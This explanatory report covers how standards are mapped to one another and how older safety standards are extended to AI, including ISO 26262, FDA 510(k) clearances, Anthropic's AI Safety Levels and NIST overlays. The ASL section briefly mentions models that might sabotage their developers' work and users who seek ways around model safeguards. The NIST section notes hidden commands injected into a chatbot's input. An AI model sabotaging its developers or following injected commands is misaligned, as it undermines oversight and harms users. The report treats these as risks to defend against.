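A structural mapping is the most objective of these because the mapper only copies an existing hierarchy. It is of little use to the vendor, though, because it doesn't show whether a part is required or optional. A supportive mapping is more informative, but it uses "supports" to link one requirement to another, not to link evidence to a claim.

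NIST keeps a public catalogue of mappings under its National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program, which accepts every style of mapping except the structural one. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) explains that each entry compares a NIST document with another document. NIST screens submissions and opens them to public comment for 30 days, but it doesn't validate the pairs if the other document belongs to someone else. Keller and colleagues advise readers who have a choice to prefer a mapping with labelled relationships to a plain crosswalk, but NIST still accepts plain crosswalks. In February the team for P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for software supply-chain risks, announced that the programme had accepted one.

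### How two requirements compare

A set theory mapping uses five relations. If each item is the set of things it requires, the last column of this table follows from the definitions.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | What meeting A settles about B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B demand the same things | All of it |
| Superset of | A demands everything in B, and more | All of it |
| Subset of | B demands everything in A, and more | Part of it |
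| Intersects with | A and B share some demands, and each has others | Part of it |
| No relationship | A and B share no demands | Nothing |

A vendor that meets A can treat B as met only if the table lists A as "equal" to B or a "superset of" B. The direction matters too, because "superset of" becomes "subset of" when someone reads the table from right to left.

The mapper must also give a rationale, which is the basis for comparing two items: their wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic), or the results of carrying them out (functional).

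Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical clauses on access control, from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework. Both require an organisation to issue, manage, verify, revoke and audit identities and credentials. The cybersecurity clause covers "authorized devices, users, and processes", and the privacy clause covers "authorized individuals, processes, and devices". Under a syntactic rationale, which compares wording, the clauses intersect because each has a word that the other lacks. Under a semantic rationale, which compares meaning, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in the two frameworks. If users are only some of the individuals, the cybersecurity clause is a subset of the privacy clause.

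NIST's published mapping lists the pair as "semantic" and "equal". That is a judgement about how the two documents define their terms elsewhere. For example, a cleaner with a key to the server room might be an authorised individual without being a user of any computer.

A label can mislead even when it comes with a rationale. In December 2025, NIST added a format for mappings to OSCAL, its machine-readable language for security controls, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2025). An example in NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* compares "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above", where TLS is the encryption that protects web connections. Under a syntactic rationale, NIST labels the first control a subset of the second, because it has less strict requirements. Under a functional rationale, NIST labels it a superset, because four versions of TLS would satisfy it and only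 two would satisfy the second.

A hospital that runs TLS 1.0 meets the control that NIST calls the superset and fails the other one. This is the reverse of the table above, because the sets here contain acceptable solutions instead of demands. In a functional example from Scarfone and colleagues, by contrast, the superset, "Physical access to assets is managed and protected", is harder to meet than its subset, "Physical access to data and devices is managed". A reader therefore has to know what the sets contain to interpret the word "superset".

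Mappers may also score the strength of a relationship from 0 to 10. Under NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), the instructions for submitting mappings, an equal pair gets 10, and mappers use their own judgement within broad bands for other pairs. Under the same instructions, mappers should generally use the strictest rationale that applies (syntactic is the strictest, functional the loosest), but should also choose the rationale and relation that maximise the score. These rules can conflict. For the access-control clauses, comparing the wording gives "intersects with" and a score of at most 9, while the looser comparison of meaning gives "equal" and a 10.

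### What a plain crosswalk leaves out

Deleting the labels from a richer mapping turns it into a plain crosswalk, which contains only the pairs. Scarfone and colleagues offer this as a way to combine mappings made in different styles. But recovering the labels requires rereading both documents, because two equal requirements look the same in the crosswalk as two that share one demand out of ten.

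If someone removes the labels from a mapping but keeps every pair, a contradiction also looks like any other pair. Suppose one standard requires the hospital to delete test records after 30 days and another requires it to keep them for ten years. A supportive mapping would label this pair "contrary". Without the label, a reader would probably count the row in the vendor's favour.

Switching between the richer styles can lose information too. Scarfone and colleagues convert "equal" to "equivalent" automatically, and they treat a subset as an integral part of the larger item. They have no automatic conversion for "intersects with", because it records that two items overlap but not how. In that case, an expert has to compare the texts again or accept a plain crosswalk.

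### Chains of mappings

Often nobody has mapped the two documents that a reader cares about, but each has a mapping to a third. The OLIR catalogue has a tool that uses the third document to suggest pairs of related items. In an example from Keller and colleagues, one requirement in a NIST publication on protecting sensitive government information leads, through a control in NIST's main catalogue of controls, to four items in the Cybersecurity Framework. The reader can then study those four instead of searching the whole framework. Keller and colleagues say that derived mappings like this are neither verified nor authoritative, and that even when the relationship is "equal", carrying out one item does not imply compliance with the other.

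Some relations do hold across a chain of mappings. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. If A includes everything in B, and B includes everything in C, then a vendor that meets A also meets C, though a vendor that meets only C may fall far short of A.

If standard A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, A and C may still have no requirements in common. For example, A might require staff training and pre-release testing, B might require pre-release testing and an incident log, and C might require an incident log and insurance.

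Mapping through a hub can fail even when neither link is a mere overlap. For example, a hub control might require the vendor to test the system before use and monitor it afterwards, while one standard requires only the testing and another only the monitoring. Each standard's requirement is a subset of the hub control, but the two have nothing in common. *A Complexity Dichotomy in Spatial Reasoning via Ramsey Theory* (2020), a mathematical paper, tabulates how the same five relations combine. Two overlaps in a row, or a subset followed by a superset, leave any of the five possible.

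The term "supports" needs similar care. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. A register of software versions supports testing each release, because engineers need to know what to test. Testing supports a low miss rate, because it exposes faults that engineers can correct. But even a perfect register does not reduce misses if the hospital runs no tests.

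Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2010), in *Lost in Translation?*, measured how often chains of links are correct in other fields. They took links between terms with the same or nearly the same meaning in medical, cultural-heritage and library vocabularies, joined the links two at a time, and had experts judge samples of the results. In the medical vocabularies, 94 per cent of the original links and 92 per cent of the chains were correct. But most of those chains joined terms with matching names. When the terms at the two ends did not have similar names, only 68 per cent of the medical chains and 56 per cent of the cultural-heritage chains were correct.

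One successful chain went from "cranial skeleton" through "cranium" to "skull". Another went from "blurred vision" to "vision abnormal", a broader term. Tordai and colleagues call this *semantic drift*, and many of their failed chains ended at a broader, narrower or related term. Two standards rarely word a requirement the same way, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. However, a requirement is more complicated than a term, and the study did not include any standards.

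People who link vocabularies have rules to limit the errors that chaining links can introduce. *SKOS Reference*, a web standard edited by Miles and Bechhofer (2009), includes a "close match" link for terms that some search applications can treat as interchangeable. To avoid "compound errors", its definition does not let a chain of close matches establish a new one, as reproduced on the page *skos:closeMatch* from Statens vegvesen, the Norwegian roads authority. Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* excludes "related" and "see also" links from chaining. These links are about as informative as the pairs in a plain crosswalk. Another remedy, from *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM*, is to store each chained link together with the links it came from, so that a reader can check every step.

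### What 50 per cent coverage means

The vendor's crosswalk pairs 20 of the AI standard's 40 requirements, so the brochure could advertise 50 per cent coverage. Companies use mappings for this purpose. Slides from the OSCAL Foundation (2025) describe building an internal framework and mapping it to outside requirements "to demonstrate coverage".

Suppose that in 8 of the 20 pairs, the software standard's requirement equals the AI standard's or includes all of it, and in the other 12 it includes only part of it. A vendor that meets the software standard then also meets 8 of the AI standard's 40 requirements, or 20 per cent. It still has work to do on the other 32, though perhaps less on the 12 with a partial match.

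NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* defines coverage more carefully. It counts equal and equivalent pairs in full and other pairs as "an appropriate fraction". If each of the 12 partial matches counts as half, the vendor's coverage is (8 + 6)/40, or 35 per cent. If each counts as a quarter, it is 27.5 per cent. NIST doesn't prescribe the fraction, and the default method, labelled "arbitrary", is an estimate with no strict formula. The same table can therefore yield 50, 35, 27.5 or 20 per cent, and only the 20 per cent figure is the share of requirements the vendor has finished with.

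The vendor may meet more than 20 per cent, because two partial matches can together cover a whole requirement. For example, one may require tests on adults and the other tests on children, while the AI standard requires both. An empty row doesn't prove a gap, since Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships. NIST's format index also warns against inferring anything from what a mapping leaves out.

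Coverage also depends on the level of detail at which it is measured. NIST's main control catalogue has 20 families of controls. If each family contained ten controls, a standard that matched one control in every family would cover 100 per cent of the families but 10 per cent of the controls. The OLIR catalogue marks a mapping as "comprehensive" when every item in the outside document maps to something in the NIST document, so a plain crosswalk can qualify even if the paired items barely overlap.

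Multiplying coverage figures along a chain of mappings doesn't work either. Suppose one standard settles 20 of the 40 requirements in a second, and 20 requirements in the second each settle a different one of the 40 in a third. The first standard may settle anywhere from none to half of the third, depending on how many of the second standard's requirements are involved in both steps.

All these percentages give every requirement the same weight. The 8 requirements the vendor has settled might concern document formats and staff lists, while the remaining 32 include testing the assistant on real patients.

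### From a requirement to its effect

Even if all 40 pairs were equal, the crosswalk would not show that the vendor had carried out any of the requirements. A functional rationale compares the results two controls would have if an organisation carried them out. Keller and colleagues state that using OLIR mappings does not demonstrate or certify compliance, though it can help an organisation work towards it.

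A mapping can help an assessor find evidence to reuse, but the assessor still has to check whether that evidence is sufficient. NIST expects accurate mappings to make assessments cheaper, because results collected for one standard can count towards another. In the TLS example, an assessor checking the looser control needs to establish only that the hospital uses TLS. If the assessor's record also notes that the version is 1.3, the same record supports the stricter control. If it notes only that TLS was switched on, someone has to go back and check the version.

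Scarfone and colleagues also suggest using a supportive mapping to link test results for an encryption module to the requirements of a federal standard. Such a mapping would contain evidence about an actual product, but the evidence could still concern either whether a control is in place or whether it works.

A hospital may not always carry out a requirement, and the requirement may not always work even when carried out. Suppose both standards require the half-hourly recheck, and the assistant tells 100 patients with real emergencies to wait. The requirement covers all 100, but the hospital's time stamps show that nurses rechecked 90 of them within half an hour. The nurses recognised the emergency in 54 of those 90.

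To get the last figure, the hospital has to find out later which waiting patients had emergencies, including those who went home, and look at those patients separately. If nurses skip most rechecks on crowded nights, when more emergencies arrive, an on-time rate of 90 per cent for all waiting patients can hide a much lower rate for those who needed the recheck.

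## Applying a standard to systems it was not written for

A vendor can also apply an old standard directly to a new kind of product instead of preparing a crosswalk. Suppose hospitals once used a triage program made of 200 rules coded by engineers, and the standard for such programs required a second engineer to read every line. These reviews caught many mistakes, and hospitals came to trust the standard. The vendor of the triage assistant, a trained model, now follows the same standard and tells the hospital that programs developed this way have a good safety record.

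An analogical extension applies a standard, threshold or past approval to a kind of system it was not intended for, on the ground that the new system is like the old ones. The old programs' record is evidence about those programs, but it supports a claim about the assistant only if the reasons for that record still hold for the assistant.

### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion is never certain and can be very weak. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think the other planets had inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, several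 have moons, and all turn on an axis.

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for each side. For the triage assistant, it might look like this:

| | Older program (source) | Triage assistant (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorts patients by notes and vital signs | The same |
| Setting | Emergency department, with nurses rechecking | The same |
| Where its rules come from | Engineers wrote them | Training produced them |
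| Typical dangerous error | A wrong rule in the code | A kind of patient missing from the training data |
| Effect of a second engineer reading the code | Catches many such errors | *Inferred:* catches many such errors |

Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations hold within a column, for example when one feature causes another. Reid's argument had plenty of horizontal relations, but it also needed a vertical one, a link between having a moon and supporting life. In the table above, the vertical relation is that reading the code catches errors *because* the errors are in the code, where an engineer can recognise them. That relation does not hold in the third and fourth rows, and more similarities, such as the same screen or the same nurses, would not restore it.

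Later philosophers gave this point more weight. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, Paul Bartha objected that Hesse's theory relies too heavily on horizontal relations and proposed a model built around the links between the shared features and the inferred one.

Courts reason in a similar way. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, even though a crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is. He had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects, so that reason for the rule did not apply.

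### Four conditions for a sound extension

People trust a safety standard because the practice it prescribes controlled a hazard in one field. That trust carries over to AI only if four conditions hold.

- The hazard arises in the same way. The old program's dangerous errors came from engineers' mistakes. Many of the assistant's errors will come from its training data, even if its engineers make no mistake in the code.

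- The practice still acts on the hazard. A second engineer can read the assistant's code, but the rule for recognising a heart attack is not in it.

- Thresholds keep their meaning. Suppose the standard also requires tests that run every line of code. For the old program, that meant trying patients who set off each of the 200 rules. In many trained models almost every line runs for every patient, so a single test could score close to 100 per cent.

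- Assessors can gather the same evidence. The old programs changed rarely and built up ten years of fault reports. If the vendor retrains the assistant every three months, no version will ever have a record like that.

When a condition fails, the practice may still be worth following. Reading the code, for example, could catch a fault that swaps two patients' files. But the vendor can no longer cite the standard's record as evidence about missed emergencies.

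### Car software and trained models

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, and recommends development techniques for each grade. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines which parts of the first edition still work when engineers train a component instead of programming it.

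The software part of the standard lists 75 techniques, 34 for individual components and 41 for the way components fit together. Salay and colleagues assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside components, so they reported results for the 34. About 40 per cent of these did not apply at all. They were rules about code, such as a ban on using one variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a trained model. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through a component's code together. The rest applied unchanged, mostly because they involve only the component's inputs and outputs. Engineers can still inject faults on purpose, for instance by breaking links in a neural network.

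Many of the techniques that the standard highly recommends still applied to trained components, but mostly at the lower hazard grades. The standard therefore fitted these components least well at the highest grades.

These counts show whether engineers can apply a technique to a trained component, but not whether the technique controls the hazard. For example, testing values at the edge of the permitted range is a good way to find faults in a program that reads a speed sensor. Engineers can run the same kind of test on a pedestrian detector, but no one has defined the boundary between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian".

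Salay and colleagues think the deeper problem is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and then check each stage of the work against that specification. A training set is only a collection of examples. Engineers can write partial rules, such as that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, and use them to discard some false detections, but a full definition of a pedestrian may be impossible.

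Some of the hazards also differ. The standard defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by a malfunction, but a driver who trusts automated steering too much and stops watching the road may crash without any malfunction. However, most software failures are wrong outputs for some input, and a trained component fails in the same way, so Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing methods of failure analysis still apply.

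They recommend widening the definition of a hazard, relaxing the requirement for complete specifications in tasks such as perception, and adding requirements for training data. For serious hazards they also recommend backups, such as a second pedestrian detector that uses a different model and different training data. They advise against training one network to drive the whole car, because such a network has no stable components for an assessor to examine. Lastly, they suggest stating each requirement by its purpose. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make software easier to understand, so the standard could require any accepted technique that does so. Requirements stated this way are easier to apply to new systems, but the assessor must then decide whether the new technique achieves the purpose, and the old technique's track record is not evidence that it does.

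A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted every requirement in the software part for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and proposed new requirements where it found gaps. It said that understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy".

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and a companion standard, ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. The specification covers harm from a trained component's inadequate outputs as well as from hardware faults and engineering mistakes. It also describes how to manage training and test data throughout a system's life and how to build an assurance argument from the results. Carmakers now have guidance on specifications and data, where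 they previously had to improvise. But the document is too new to have a long safety record. Meeting it is therefore a reason to examine the carmaker's argument and data, which must support the safety claim.

### Medical devices that descend from earlier ones

US law allows manufacturers to justify a new medical device by analogy with an older one. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kind of safety question. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* identified 691 AI devices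 that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7 per cent) took this route.

In 2023, Muehlematter and colleagues traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI. That is mildly reassuring, but some failures may not lead to recalls, because a hospital that misses a tumour may never find out that the software missed it too.

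A newer study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a similar pattern among 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. The devices relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 50 (35.5 per cent) did not use AI.

If the predicate does not use AI, it is doubtful that the hazard arises in the same way in the new system. Suppose an older program measures a tumour after a radiologist has outlined it, and a new program finds the outline itself. Both are meant to measure tumours, and both can get the measurement wrong. The new program can also overlook the tumour, perhaps only on images from a scanner that was rare in its training data, and years of safe use of the old program provide no evidence about that error.

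Small differences can add up over a long chain of comparisons, as they do in chains of overlapping standards. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had themselves come through 510(k). The other four had come through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate. Nearly every device in the 2024 group was therefore cleared by comparison with a device that had itself been cleared by comparison. If regulators accepted each new device that found at least 98 per cent as many tumours as its predecessor, then after five generations the latest device might find only 90 per cent as many as the first, even though every comparison was sound. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new device with the best one available, or with a fixed level of performance.

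Recent predicates use more similar technology, but they have had less time to build a record. Fourteen predicates served more than one of the 2024 devices, with a median of 1.4 years between the predicate's own clearance and its reuse.

Manufacturers also submit tests, so the approvals don't rest on resemblance alone, but the published evidence is limited. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 368 had any details of a study, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. The median sample size was 300 among the 323 devices that reported one. If the triage assistant had faced 300 emergencies and missed none, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1 in 100, ten times the rate in the brochure. Demographic details were available for only 31 devices, so readers usually can't compare the test patients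 with their own. These figures concern public reporting, and the FDA may have seen more.

*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses deposits in the heart's arteries, explains that clearance certifies a product as substantially equivalent to its predicate. A doctor cannot conclude from clearance that patients benefit, or that two products now on sale would give comparable results for the same patient.

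### AI Safety Levels and biosafety levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023 and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. The lowest of the four biosafety levels is for teaching laboratories with harmless microbes, and the highest is for agents such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory chooses a level by assessing how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what the staff will do with the microbe. Each level has its own working practices, equipment and building features.

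The AI version began with the same structure, but Anthropic has since dropped much of it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes. At first, "ASL" referred to both models and their safeguards. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards and defined separate capability thresholds to trigger them. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy has used ASLs only to describe protections already in place. For more capable future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

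The four conditions help explain why the original structure did not last. A microbe usually escapes by accident, through the air, a needle or a contaminated glove. The policy addresses people who deliberately use a model to make weapons, thieves who copy it, and models that might sabotage their developers' work. Laboratories also keep dangerous microbes inside, while AI companies sell access to their models.

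An air filter stops particles of a given size however dangerous they are, but a model's safeguards face people who want forbidden answers, look for ways around the filters, and share what they find. Anthropic expects its protections to meet its own recommendations for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

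Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the abilities it had in mind required them. In 2026 it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May, and the one for automated research in April and July. It acknowledges that the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It is reasonable to revise thresholds as knowledge improves, but someone comparing two models assessed under different versions of the policy can't assume that the same label means the same danger.

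The largest difference is in the evidence. Biosafety rules draw on decades of records of infections among laboratory workers. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so developers have to predict the danger from tests and from experience with earlier models, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does in one of its claims about misalignment. In 2024 Anthropic removed a fixed sixfold safety margin from its testing method because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

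The analogy did supply a useful idea, that protections should become stronger as the danger grows. Without the fixed lists, Anthropic can change its safeguards when it learns that one doesn't work, but outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties judge the arguments.

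Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may be right, but a laboratory handling Ebola has to meet the same requirements whatever other laboratories do. A reader who knows biosafety levels could easily expect the requirements of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to be just as independent of what other developers do.

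### Security controls for AI

NIST is taking a more cautious approach. It is adapting its main control catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI one control at a time through overlays, which are selections of controls adjusted for a particular technology or use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* starts from the premise that organisations can manage risks to AI systems with methods "similar to those required for any type of software".

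An outline issued by NIST (2026) in January shows how the adaptation works. NIST starts with a catalogue of known attacks on AI and looks for controls that would counter each one. It then marks the controls that an organisation with ordinary security should already have, and adjusts the selected controls for a specific use. The outline covers two uses of predictive AI, forecasting machine breakdowns and screening job applicants.

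Starting from attacks is a good way to test an extension, because the authors have to state which hazard each control is meant to address. For example, one control requires an organisation to analyse the impact of a change before making it. The outline extends this analysis to the model's behaviour, because a minor change of settings could significantly alter it. Another control is meant to prevent data leaks, which in ordinary software mostly means watching for files that leave the network. With a trained model, an attacker may be able to reconstruct training data from the answers to normal-looking questions, so the outline suggests testing for that.

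The adjustments are modest so far. The outline covers eleven controls, and NIST does not change the requirement in any of them. It adds explanatory text to all eleven and a suggested schedule to the one on vulnerability scanning. An organisation could therefore meet the wording of a control as before and ignore the new explanation. However, NIST presents the eleven only as illustrations and invites proposals for controls that the catalogue lacks.

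The outline recommends checking a model's input for hidden commands, much as security software detects SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web form. That check works because database commands follow a strict grammar. It could work for a model that reads sensor values, but it might fail for a chatbot. A chatbot takes both its instructions and its data as ordinary language, and an attacker can phrase the same command in countless ways. A separate overlay will cover such systems.

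The project is behind schedule. In January, NIST planned to publish the first two drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 20 October, it still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. The update changed the project's name because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST is also revising the list of attacks. In November, it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which concentrates on attacks against AI agents, for comment until 18 December.

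Even finished overlays would cover only part of what a hospital needs to know, because they aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An assistant could follow them and be secure against every attacker but still miss heart attacks.

### Borrowed words and borrowed limits

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI developers using the vocabulary of safety engineering without meeting its requirements, which they call "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives, which speeds up the military use of AI while lowering safety and security. They define a risk threshold as a measure of how much risk a society or a person is willing to bear. They argue that the industry has taken the decision about how much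 risk to accept away from democratic processes by pointing to an arms race and to speculative existential dangers. They propose holding foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, to the same established thresholds as other safety-critical and defence systems.

The finding that many techniques in ISO 26262 don't apply to trained components is about the methods for showing that a system stays within a limit on risk, not the limit itself. Those methods depend on the technology and sometimes have to change with it. The limit should stay the same, because the people who might be harmed have no reason to accept a higher risk of death when the software is a neural network.

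Aviation shows how hard it can be to keep a standard's limit for a system when the standard's methods don't work on it. Under the usual guidance for large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to reach that total. Engineers therefore rely on backup systems, known failure rates of parts and strict control of how they write software. If a trained model had sole control of the aircraft, the limit would mean the same thing, but much of that evidence would be unavailable.

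Khlaaf and West would keep such a model out of that role until someone can provide the evidence. Their argument is strongest for uses that already have an accepted limit, such as flight control. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, because the probability of harm depends heavily on what other people decide to do, and engineers have no failure rates for those decisions. A developer of such a chatbot may need new methods, but it should say they are new and avoid names that suggest a long record.

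### When an analogy replaces the test

A new field has to start from the practices of neighbouring fields. If AI developers had waited for standards with a long record in AI, they would have had none in the meantime. Old standards also contain knowledge about how projects go wrong. Much of it applies to any technology because it concerns human mistakes, such as forgetting to record changes or testing the wrong version.

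Analogies are also useful for suggesting what to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was studying synthetic compounds with a structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The resemblance to morphine was a good reason to test meperidine, but not enough to justify prescribing it without those tests.

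The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two meanings of "plausible" that fit this distinction. In one, found in the work of John Stuart Mill, every relevant resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. In the other, a plausible idea has only passed a first screening and deserves investigation. A vendor makes a mistake when it collects enough resemblances to justify an investigation and then presents them as the investigation's result.

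The triage vendor could use the old standard as a source of questions, which is the first way it helped Schaumann. Reading the code was meant to find wrong rules before they harmed a patient. To serve the same purpose with a trained model, the vendor could take records of real heart attacks, remove the mention of chest pain and check whether the assistant still sends for a doctor. If it instead files a report that a second engineer has read all the code, it is relying on the analogy in place of a test, and the report would be just as clean if the assistant failed on every one of those records.

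A misleading analogy may also become entrenched, according to the encyclopedia, as researchers construct data that conform to it. A score of 100 per cent for lines of code tested is an example. It looks like a result about the assistant, and it will look equally good for the next version. Past success can mislead in a similar way even when the technology has not changed. For example, the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, relied on its thirty years of flying.

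Sometimes nobody can run the test. Archaeologists in Peru found marks on the necks of ancient clay pots and could not ask the potters what they meant. Potters there today use such marks to recognise their own work in a shared kiln, and that comparison may be the best evidence anyone will ever have. Claims about AI catastrophes that have never happened can also be impossible to test directly. A developer may then have to argue partly by analogy, but it can say so, list the differences that matter, and claim no more confidence than the comparison supports. The triage vendor can test its claim directly because hospitals keep records of heart attacks.

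## Published crosswalks between AI standards and laws

Standards bodies and lawmakers have now written documents for AI, so vendors no longer have to rely on standards written for other technology. A vendor that sells in both Europe and the United States may face ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance released in January 2023. These documents address many of the same topics, and several organisations have published crosswalks, tables that pair items in one document with related items in another. A hospital that receives a crosswalk from a vendor needs to know how far meeting one item in a pair shows that the vendor meets the other.

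### NIST's list of crosswalks

The AI RMF has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that pair the framework with documents from ISO, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and elsewhere. Most of the tables come from outside NIST. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS/AI, an American standards committee, supplied the current ones for ISO/IEC 23894 (managing AI risks) and ISO/IEC 42005 (assessing how an AI system affects people).

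NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document comprehensively covers the other. Its staff check that the table reflects the AI RMF accurately, that the other document is free to use online, and that the table contains no advertising. The conditions do not include accuracy about the other document, so a table that misrepresents ISO/IEC 42001, for example, could still be listed.

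### Three rows of the ISO/IEC 42001 table

Microsoft's table, which NIST hosts, matches each of the 72 subcategories to at least one ISO item. It has no labels showing whether the paired items are equal, one includes the other, or they only overlap. Readers have to work that out from the two texts, as in these three rows.

Under Map 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance. The table pairs this NIST item with clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones and to identify the risks and opportunities for its management system. An organisation that meets the clause and writes its criteria down has also met Map 1.5, but the reverse does not hold. A vendor could satisfy Map 1.5 by writing down that one missed emergency in 1,000 is tolerable, without doing anything else the clause requires.

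Under NIST's Govern 2.2, staff and partners should receive training in AI risk management. The table matches this item only with ISO clause 7.2, "Competence", which requires people working under the organisation's control to be competent through education, training or experience. The two items overlap but are not equivalent. A company can meet the ISO clause without training anyone if it hires only experienced specialists. Sending everybody on a course meets the NIST item, but the company may fall short of the ISO clause if it never checks whether they learned anything.

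Measure 2.6 matters most to a hospital. It calls for a demonstration that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. The table lists four ISO items beside it: event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and AI risk assessment. Suppose the triage vendor keeps the logs, monitors the assistant, tests it and assesses the risks, and finds that the assistant misses 1 emergency in 50. The vendor has carried out all four activities, but they have shown that the assistant is dangerous. The items overlap, since both documents call for regular assessment, but the four ISO items call for activities, while the NIST item also calls for a result.

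Three of those four items come from Annex B of the standard, which gives guidance on implementing the 38 controls in Annex A. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, so even a certified vendor may not have implemented every control the table refers to.

Other rows, such as the one for Measure 2.7, are harder to interpret. That measure concerns security and resilience, but the table pairs it with seven items on subjects such as roles, data and objectives. None of their titles mentions security, and the row omits verification and validation. The text under those titles may deal with security, but a reader can't tell why the mapper chose them.

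The table also labels some items inconsistently. It lists B.3.2 twice as "AI roles and responsibilities" and once as "Management review inputs", and it lists B.2.2 as both "AI policy" and "Customers". In the mismatched entries, the number and the title refer to different parts of the standard. These errors are easy to correct, but they remain on a page that NIST staff review.

### The tables for ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005

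The NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 has only four rows, one for each function of the AI RMF. The Map row pairs "Context is recognized and risks related to context are identified" with a long list of clauses, and the clause on recording and reporting appears in the rows for Map, Measure and Manage. The table works as an index, but it isn't detailed enough to judge whether the two sides of a pair are equal or one includes the other.

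It does list a clause on communication and consultation as having no match in the AI RMF. A reader could dispute even that, because the AI RMF has a category on engaging with the people who build, use and are affected by AI.

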